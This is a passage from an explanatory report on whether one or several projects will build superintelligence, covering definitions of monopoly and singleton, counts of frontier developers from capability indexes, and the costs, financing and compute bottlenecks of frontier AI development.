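# One Superintelligence Project or Several: Capital, R&amp;D Costs and the Number of Frontier Developers

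## What counts as a project, a monopoly and an oligopoly

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system that beats everyone at chess, or even at mathematics, is not superintelligent if office workers still do much of their own job better. No superintelligence exists. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the daily work of a research organisation. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

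Several companies have nevertheless made superintelligence their declared aim. People disagree about whether one of them will build it far ahead of the rest or a few large organisations will build it at about the same time. Much of this disagreement is about what words mean, so someone who thinks OpenAI is winning and someone who thinks nobody has a lead may be looking at the same numbers.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

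Today's leading systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of a developer's work goes into finding good values for these parameters.

Developing a model starts with research, in which staff test new network designs or data mixtures on small models, which are cheap to train, and discard most of what they try. The ideas that work go into the final training run, in which many thousands of chips process a huge body of text for weeks or months. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next ones. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming jobs or mathematical problems, a checker grades the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever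 produced good grades.

Inference means running the finished model for users. Each question uses chip time, so the cost of inference grows with use, whereas research and training cost the same for one customer as for a billion. Developers can often use the same chips for inference as for research and training, so a developer that sells more answers this month may have fewer chips left for experiments.

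A project is an organisation, or a group under one command, that trains its own models and decides how they are used. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on somebody else's model is not a project, however much money it has raised. If a government merged two laboratories under one director, two projects would become one, even if the laboratories kept their names. One project may also sell the same model as two products. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, with strong safeguards in Fable and an application process for Mythos.

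A frontier developer is a project whose best model is within a stated number of months of the best model anywhere. The counts below depend heavily on how many months are allowed.

### Four claims that pass for one

People who fear that "one company will win AI" may mean that one firm will dominate sales, that one project will have the most capable system, that one project could take over the world, or that the world will end up with a single authority at the top. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

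A firm could have a monopoly by sales volume without having the most capable system. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, a model it built for repetitive jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8, eighty times as much. A firm with a low-priced model could handle most of the world's AI traffic without owning the best system. The reverse is also possible. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that the former OpenAI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reached a valuation of $30 billion with no product. If its researchers got to superintelligence first, it would have a monopoly of capability with no market share.

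Here, "monopoly" without a qualifier means a capability monopoly, in which only one project has the most capable class of system. In an oligopoly, roughly two to six projects have systems close enough in capability that each project must take the others into account.

Having the best AI system falls far short of being able to overpower everyone else with it. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates that OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first on its index of model capability for 352 days from March 2023. OpenAI gained a great deal of revenue and fame in that time, but it gained no military power and its competitors remained close behind. Whether a lead would have different effects once AI systems do the research is a separate dispute about the speed of progress, which can't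 be resolved from the GPT-4 case.

A decisive advantage may also go unused. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its early stockpile was small, so the monopoly may never have been decisive, but some people at the time thought it was and urged the government to exploit it. The government didn't, and the world kept its many sovereign states.

Bostrom also uses the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can control its domain and hold off every threat to its supremacy. That agency could be a dominant AI, a world government, whether democratic or tyrannical, or a set of global rules with real provisions for enforcement. Because global rules can be enough, a singleton can contain more than one project. Suppose that four projects in two countries reach superintelligence within the same few months, and that none can overpower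 the others. Their governments sign an agreement that limits further training, puts inspectors into every large data centre and gives a joint authority the power to switch a data centre off. If the authority can enforce this against the signatories as well as outsiders, the world is a singleton, even though it still has four projects and four sellers. The authority may by then have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, but no project ever had one.

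So market share is weak evidence about who has the best model, and having the best model is weak evidence that a company could rule. The rest of this section is about capability, the only one of the four that is measured regularly.

### How many frontier developers there are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score per model. Epoch AI gives more weight to the more informative tests and sets the scale so that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into a gap in months, with four months equal to a little under 5 points.

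Here are nine developers' best scores from Epoch AI's table of data to June 2026, with the gaps converted at that rate.

| Developer | Country | Best-scoring model | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
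| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the best model a developer may be and still count. Scores from a single day in June 2026 give one (a monopoly) if only the developer of the best model counts, two (a duopoly) if a developer may be four months behind, and at least nine if it may be a year behind.

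By the autumn Google had moved up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had put Astra two points above Fable 5.1, so Google was probably within two months of the top. That makes three frontier developers under the four-month rule, and two even under the rule that counts only the best. The one-year count for late 2026 is less certain. It stays at nine if the other six developers are still as far behind the top as they were in June. Some have kept releasing models, including Alibaba, which released Qwen4-Max in November. But the top score rises about 14 points a year, so a developer that hasn't improved since June would soon fall out of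 the count.

The French developer Mistral is hard to classify. Its NeMo model scored 118 in July 2024, but that model was small and is now old. Without a comparable score for a current flagship, Mistral belongs in neither of the two narrower counts and may or may not belong in the widest.

The best-model rule is nearly useless for telling a monopoly from an oligopoly, because it picks one winner (or a tie) in either case. The result also depends on the test, and three different models took first place across two tests in about a month. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on that index against Carbon's 60, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026). By 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and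 colleagues, 2026) had ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own test of economically valuable work, while calling it bad at software engineering.

The one-year rule, by contrast, counts too many developers. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. If that still holds, a model a year behind the leader can complete tasks only about a seventh as long. The leader probably wouldn't have to reckon with such a rival, at least in a contest of pure capability. A model four months behind can complete tasks about half as long as the leader can, which looks more like competition. The four-month cutoff is still a judgement call, and noise in the scores can change the count. In June the 90% ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (158 to 170) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (153 to 163)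 overlapped, so Google's exclusion from that month's count was uncertain.

Grouping the developers by country changes the number again. The nine developers of June 2026 come from two countries, five from the United States and four from China (counting Google's DeepMind as American, though its headquarters are in London). Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI puts the Chinese lag at seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The four-month rule therefore gives one country, or at most two when the Chinese lag is at its shortest, and the one-year rule usually gives two. A defence ministry counting countries could correctly see a near-monopoly in the same industry where a competition authority counting firms correctly sees three strong ones.

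Developers are harder to separate by compute supplier. Google runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their capacity from larger companies. Amazon supplies both, and Google supplies Anthropic, its direct competitor. xAI, Elon Musk's company, could not make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic in the spring of 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). If we link any two developers that share a supplier, or if one supplies the other, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all fall into one cluster. They are still four projects, because a supplier does not decide what its customers train. But a supplier can refuse to renew a contract, and a count of projects does not measure that power.

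### How often the lead changes hands

People who expect an oligopoly often point to turnover at the top. In the best-known figures, from Epoch AI, 17 models took first place in turn between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, and June 2026. Their median stay there was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead "changed hands 17 times" and took this as a sign of much fiercer competition.

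Many of these changes were from one model to another at the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for 98. The statistics count these as two short leads, although OpenAI was ahead for more than six months without a break. From April to November 2025, OpenAI's o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro followed one another at the top. Going by the scores in the same table, Google took the lead from OpenAI twice between September 2024 and June 2026, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and held it for about three weeks each time. That makes four changes of firm in 21 months. Globaia, a site that charts the index by laboratory, counts 12 changes between laboratories from GPT-4 up to a later date, when the record stood at 174.

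At least until the summer of 2026, the firm-by-firm record looks like one firm leading with others close behind, even though seven weeks per model suggests no clear leader.

The top models' scores are so close that their order sometimes depends on the edition of Epoch AI's index. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. In the later table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which changes old scores, and it counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change at the top. It says some tenures at the top would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which would inflate the scores of those that do it most.

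How often the lead changes on Artificial Analysis's index is, by itself, weak evidence of who was ahead. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, coding above all, but the index has Google and then OpenAI on top for those months. The same article, written in the spring, judged that Google could not keep pace with the front-runners, but by late October Google had the top model on the index. The turnover does show that, since early 2024, no developer has released a model that the others could not match within months.

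A ranking of released models can misstate which developer is ahead. Epoch AI dates the first publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Between those dates, in March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead among released models. If the December version of o3 was nearly as good as the one customers got in April, Google had overtaken OpenAI's released models in March but not the best model OpenAI had developed.

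Something similar happened a year later with the roles changed. In late April 2026, Epoch AI's table gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best scored model, 156.3. Under the four-month rule, OpenAI was narrowly the only frontier developer in the world. But Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos, which Second Thoughts credits with breaking records on software tests and which the table lists without a score. OpenAI's apparent monopoly probably resulted from Anthropic's choice of which models to sell.

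In both cases the hidden model belonged to a company whose public models had fallen behind, so the companies were closer than they looked or ranked in a different order. A leading company can also hold back its best model, which makes its rivals look closer than they are in published scores. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to customers it has approved. That model is at least publicly known, but a project that kept its strongest system entirely for its own research would not appear in any of these counts until it released something.

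## What it costs to stay at the frontier

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million and the purchase price of the hardware at about $800 million. The first figure covers only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Anyone who wants to repeat the run must buy the hardware or rent it from a supplier that already has, and must also pay for researchers and failed experiments.

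### Where the money goes

Final training runs account for a small part of a frontier developer's spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference, almost all of it to rent computing power from cloud companies. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from), basic research and unreleased models.

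GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives $400 million to $500 million, depending on how one calculates the middle, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. The company-wide totals are also uncertain, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

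*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Final runs took 12.3% of the R&D compute budget at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

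Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute for developing a model, including failures, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. At OpenAI in 2024, the ratio was about ten. Part of the gap arises because a company's research budget also pays for work that isn't tied to a particular model. But a project that skipped this work would have few improvements to put into its next model unless it copied them from others.

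For three developers, Epoch AI has split up the whole bill, salaries and offices included.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

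Epoch AI based the Chinese columns on audited prospectuses and the Anthropic column on press reports, and it calls the Anthropic column somewhat speculative. Anthropic's filing has since confirmed one input, the company's 2025 revenue, which Epoch AI had put at $4.5 billion. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives the figure from the filing as $4.59 billion.

Researchers are expensive, even compared with the costs in this table. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Anthropic's 2025 figures are compatible with that range. It spent $2.9 billion outside compute, and if all of that had gone to research staff, pay would have been 41% of its development cost. The true share must be lower, because the $2.9 billion also covered sales staff, rent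 and much else.

Some of it also went on data and training environments, the simulated codebases, websites and office tasks in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. There is less public evidence about this spending than about any other part of the total. Cottier and colleagues leave out the cost of acquiring data, and Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list it separately. Anything Anthropic spent on outside suppliers' data and environments in 2025 must be part of the $2.9 billion. The cost of generating data with its own models would come under R&D compute instead.

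Inference differs from the other items because customers pay for it. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and earned about $4.5 billion from it, and the difference went towards research. A project with no product, like Safe Superintelligence, avoids the inference bill but has no such surplus, so investors have to fund all of its research.

The compute items are mostly rent for data centres, buildings full of chips that the industry measures by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over the life of the equipment, with a normal return for investors, that comes to about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips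 stay useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs roughly $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the $8.5 billion.

### How fast the bill has grown

The best-known cost trend is a factor of 2.4 a year, from Cottier and colleagues. They took 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute at the time of its release. They charged each run for the value its chips lost while it lasted, on the assumption that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it. The rate, r, is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. Their formula is:

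amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and r ln 10 is about 0.32, so using a new $10,000 chip for 90 days adds about $800 to the cost of a run. The chip price includes the chip's share of the servers and networking, but not electricity, which is added separately.

Across the 41 models, this cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A check using cloud rental prices gave a factor of 2.5 a year, although the costs themselves were about twice as high. If the trend continued from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

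Those data end in 2023, but GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, roughly fit the trend. If GPT-4 cost about $80 million at rental prices, two years of growth at 2.5 times a year gives $500 million, near the upper end of the middle estimates above. After that, the cost of the final training run became a poor measure of a developer's spending. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

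The newest trend figures therefore cover whole companies. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which was more than its total costs for 2025, including salaries. These totals include inference, so part of the growth reflects new customers, and a fourfold rise in compute spending does not mean that the cost of developing a model rose fourfold.

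According to Cottier and colleagues' paraphrase, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. This looks too high for 2024 and 2025, at least for OpenAI, whose final training runs for 2024 cost about half a billion dollars in total. A $10 billion run in 2025 would have cost more than the company's entire R&D compute budget, and even a $5 billion run would have taken over half of it.

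The forecast is harder to judge for 2026 because developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute this year. If R&D takes the same share of that as in 2024, and final runs again take a tenth of R&D, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would cost just under $4 billion. A single run could cost $5 billion or more only if one of those shares has risen a good deal. However, $10 billion now looks low as a forecast of what it would cost to buy the hardware for a leading model.

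### One estimate for 2028, worked through

In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, Trevor Chow (writing as tmychow) estimated what a leading developer would have to spend on a data centre for a 2028 model. The full calculation is short and helps show which assumptions matter.

The estimate starts from GPT-4, which Chow says cost $63 million to train. Effective compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model adjusted for improvements in training methods, rose about a hundredfold over the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Chow attributes a tenfold gain to better methods and another tenfold gain to more physical compute. At the same pace, physical compute would grow about 30-fold over three more years, reaching 300 times the amount used for GPT-4. One training run would then cost about $19 billion (300 times $63 million).

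Chow derives the cost of the data centre from the cost of a training run by assuming that the data centre lasts four years and that the runs it hosts must together pay for it. GPT-4's run took three months, so 16 such runs fit into four years, and the data centre costs 16 times as much as one run, or $304 billion.

Chow then checks the multiple of 16 against chip prices. For GPT-4, it implies a data centre costing about $1 billion, four times the $250 million cost of its 25,000 A100 chips at $10,000 each. But xAI's data centre in Atlanta cost $700 million, only about twice the roughly $364 million cost of its chips. Halving the multiple to eight to match gives the lower figure, $152 billion.

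Here is how the result moves when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Cost of one run | Cost of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | $19 billion | $152–304 billion |
| GPT-4 cost $40 million, as Cottier and colleagues estimate | $12 billion | $96–192 billion |
| Physical compute grows tenfold after GPT-4.5, instead of 30-fold | $6 billion | $50–101 billion |
| The data centre lasts three years | $19 billion | $114–228 billion |
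| The $19 billion run takes six months | $19 billion | $76–152 billion |
| Compute gets cheaper at Cottier and colleagues' rate for five years | $4 billion | $30–61 billion |

The last row matters most. Chow multiplies GPT-4's cost by the growth in physical compute, which assumes that a unit of compute will cost the same in 2028 as it did for GPT-4. Chow concedes in a footnote that hardware will get cheaper but says the effect is too small to change the conclusions. At the historical rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the cost of compute falls by a factor of five over five years, which is enough to turn an investment that would strain Microsoft into one that several companies are already making. That rate may not hold while buyers are bidding against each other for every available chip, so the true figure could well lie between the first row and the last.

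Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, put the cost of the one-gigawatt campuses due in 2026 at about $45 billion each, including the chips. Epoch AI gives a similar typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. The manufacturer Foxconn puts sites with Nvidia's newest systems at $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Mujtaba in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

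At $45 billion per gigawatt, Chow's range would pay for a site of 3.4 to 6.8 gigawatts. Nesov expected the campuses serving individual AI companies to approach 5 gigawatts within a few years and cost about $200 billion each. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports the same upper figure from a study by Epoch AI. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since all three estimates depend on recent growth continuing.

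### Who can pay

Chow calculated that $152 billion would take all of Microsoft's cash plus a year of its free cash flow, the money left from operations after paying for buildings and equipment. Microsoft now expects to spend more than that in 2026 alone. The guidance in this table comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the quarterly figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and Alphabet's capital spending comes from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

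| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Together the four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion this year. Each could therefore pay for several one-gigawatt campuses, and Amazon could pay for a site in the middle of Chow's range if it built nothing else.

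Amazon's capital spending covers warehouses as well as data centres, and much of the computing capacity goes to cloud customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding these two developers' compute budgets to the four companies' capital spending would therefore overstate the money available for frontier AI. It would count some money twice, once when Amazon or Google spends it on a data centre and again when Anthropic pays it back as rent.

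The four companies are also close to the limit of what they can fund themselves. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion from operations, according to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they took in $144 billion more than they spent. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion, and both have stopped buying back their own shares. The four lost about $900 billion of market value in a day after reporting their third-quarter results. Bank of America nevertheless expects capital spending by the large cloud companies to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If so, shareholders and lenders will increasingly influence how many of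 these companies stay at the frontier.

SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, has joined them. It plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be more than Amazon is spending this year.

Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to draw on. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It reached $17 billion in the third, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth slowed and the company went back to an operating loss ($567 million). Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but nearly all of that is an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising valuation, which increased the paper value of notes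 that convert into its shares.

Anthropic's spending commitments are larger than its losses. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports commitments of $895.4 billion to buy and lease computing capacity, of which about $447.5 billion falls due before December 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Anthropic could therefore meet its commitments for a year or two even if sales stopped growing, but not all the way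 to 2030.

OpenAI was in a similar position in early 2026. Its revenue passed an annual rate of $25 billion in February, and its compute commitments for the year were about twice that. Both companies are betting that their sales will grow enough to cover the contracts they have already signed.

States have contributed mainly as investors. In February 2026, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC, 2026). The whole round would pay for about nine months of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate. A small stake doesn't give a wealth fund an AI project of its own. Private companies own most of the large AI data centres in the study that ITPro describes.

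Some of the nine frontier developers counted under the one-year rule spend far less than any of these sums. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's projected budget for that year was about 25 times as large per month, yet in June 2026 Z.ai's best model was only seven months behind OpenAI's. Staying within a year of the best model evidently costs much less than staying within four months of it, partly because later developers can learn from earlier ones, which makes it cheaper to match an older model.

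### Owning compute and renting it

A developer that rents doesn't need $38 billion at the start, but someone else has to put up the money and will want a long contract.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how this works at Anthropic. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, but it didn't have to find the money itself. Investors led by Apollo funds committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys Google-designed chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

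Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for five data centres for the chips. A company called Fluidstack rents the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay.

Interest rates roughly show how much lenders trust Anthropic on its own. Broadcom guarantees the largest part of the chip loan, which pays 5.75%. The lenders of the last $4.5 billion, who have no guarantee and are repaid last, receive 8.5%. That is expensive but hardly prohibitive, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for customers that include Anthropic and OpenAI. At $45 billion per gigawatt, this would cost about $900 billion, so one successful $50 billion deal doesn't show that the market can supply the rest.

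The case is also a poor guide to the terms newcomers would get. The guarantees came from companies that sell more chips when Anthropic expands, and the borrower's sales were growing very fast. A start-up with no customers and no supplier willing to provide a guarantee would probably have to pay far more to borrow, or buy its chips with shareholders' money.

Renting also exposes a developer to higher prices when capacity is short. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which it said was significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts and was the main reason for its operating loss. Even long contracts have become expensive. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, until May 2029, for more than 220,000 chips. If the number of chips is close to 220,000, that is about $7.80 per chip-hour, compared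 with the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. The SpaceX price looks high, although the two prices aren't strictly comparable because some of the chips may be newer and faster than the H100.

Owners are better off than renters during a shortage but worse off after it. If demand falls or a better chip comes out, an owner is left with equipment that may be worth little, while a renter can leave when the contract ends. A renter with $895 billion of commitments, however, has given up most of that freedom.

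### What money can't buy quickly

In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capital spending was not enough to meet demand for compute. Anthropic's filing from the autumn also reports that its customers want more than its available compute can supply.

Chips are the obvious bottleneck. Production is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter at the equivalent of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's. But demand still exceeds supply, so a new buyer has to wait behind earlier customers or pay more than they did. Chinese developers also face a legal barrier, since American export rules forbid direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. The data centre Huawei built with its own chips in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

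Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Memory accounted for 63% of the component cost of AI chips in Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A chip designer that can't get enough memory can't ship more chips, even if it has processors ready.

Experienced researchers are also scarce. The number of people who have worked on a frontier model has grown, from 25 contributors listed in GPT-3's paper to 284 in GPT-4's and 941 in Gemini Ultra's. But few of them can have directed a training run at the current scale, because so few projects have carried one out. A rich newcomer can hire these people away, and Chow points out that California doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. However, hiring them mostly moves experience from one project to another. Training more people takes years, and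 they would have to learn at the existing frontier developers.

AI companies also need sites for their chips. Electricity costs little compared with everything else in a data centre, but a site needs a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment before it can use any. Anthropic and Fluidstack spread their capacity over five sites partly because different developers already held the scarce grid connections. Microsoft had the money but couldn't spend it in time, and cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

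Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centres of a gigawatt or more to open in 2026, each run by a different operator. The fastest, Colossus 2, had a target of reaching a gigawatt in 12 months. Nesov thinks that even a newcomer with a national budget would need one to two years to turn its money into compute on the incumbents' scale. On that estimate, a government that approved the money in December 2026 would have its first comparable data centre running between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

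## Whether the costs favour a single project

Costs on this scale could leave room for only one project. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more firms could, and several scholars think frontier AI is such a market. Their argument is about sales, so it predicts only a market monopoly. But a developer that can't cover its costs from sales has to find other funding or drop out, and if all but one drop out, the remaining developer has the only frontier system.

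The formal test is whether costs are subadditive, which means that one firm can produce any quantity for less than two firms that share it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, write the condition as

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), with Q = Q₁ + Q₂

where C(Q) is the cost of producing the quantity Q. Suppose that a model costs $10 billion to develop and $1 to run for each task. One firm can do 20 billion tasks for $30 billion. If two firms split the tasks, each must develop its own model, so together they pay $40 billion.

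The difference is the second firm's development cost, and it would exist whether development cost $10 or $10 billion. With a constant cost per task, any fixed cost makes costs subadditive. This is true of chess apps, and there are many of them, so a market can be a natural monopoly in the formal sense and still have many sellers. The number of projects depends on how large the duplicated cost is compared with what buyers will pay.

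Tejas Narechania, a law professor, argued in 2022 that machine learning is a natural monopoly. But in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, he concedes that the fixed costs of ordinary software are small compared with those of a power plant and a grid, so competition in software wastes less.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, find a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models. They add in a footnote that a single producer would in principle be efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs, but would also have a lot of market power. They still expect a small number of leading producers, not necessarily one.

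Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk compared the AI foundation model market with general criteria for a natural monopoly in a study for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). An online outline of the study lists five: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites RAND for the view that the market has relevant characteristics of a natural monopoly, which is weaker than claiming that it is one.

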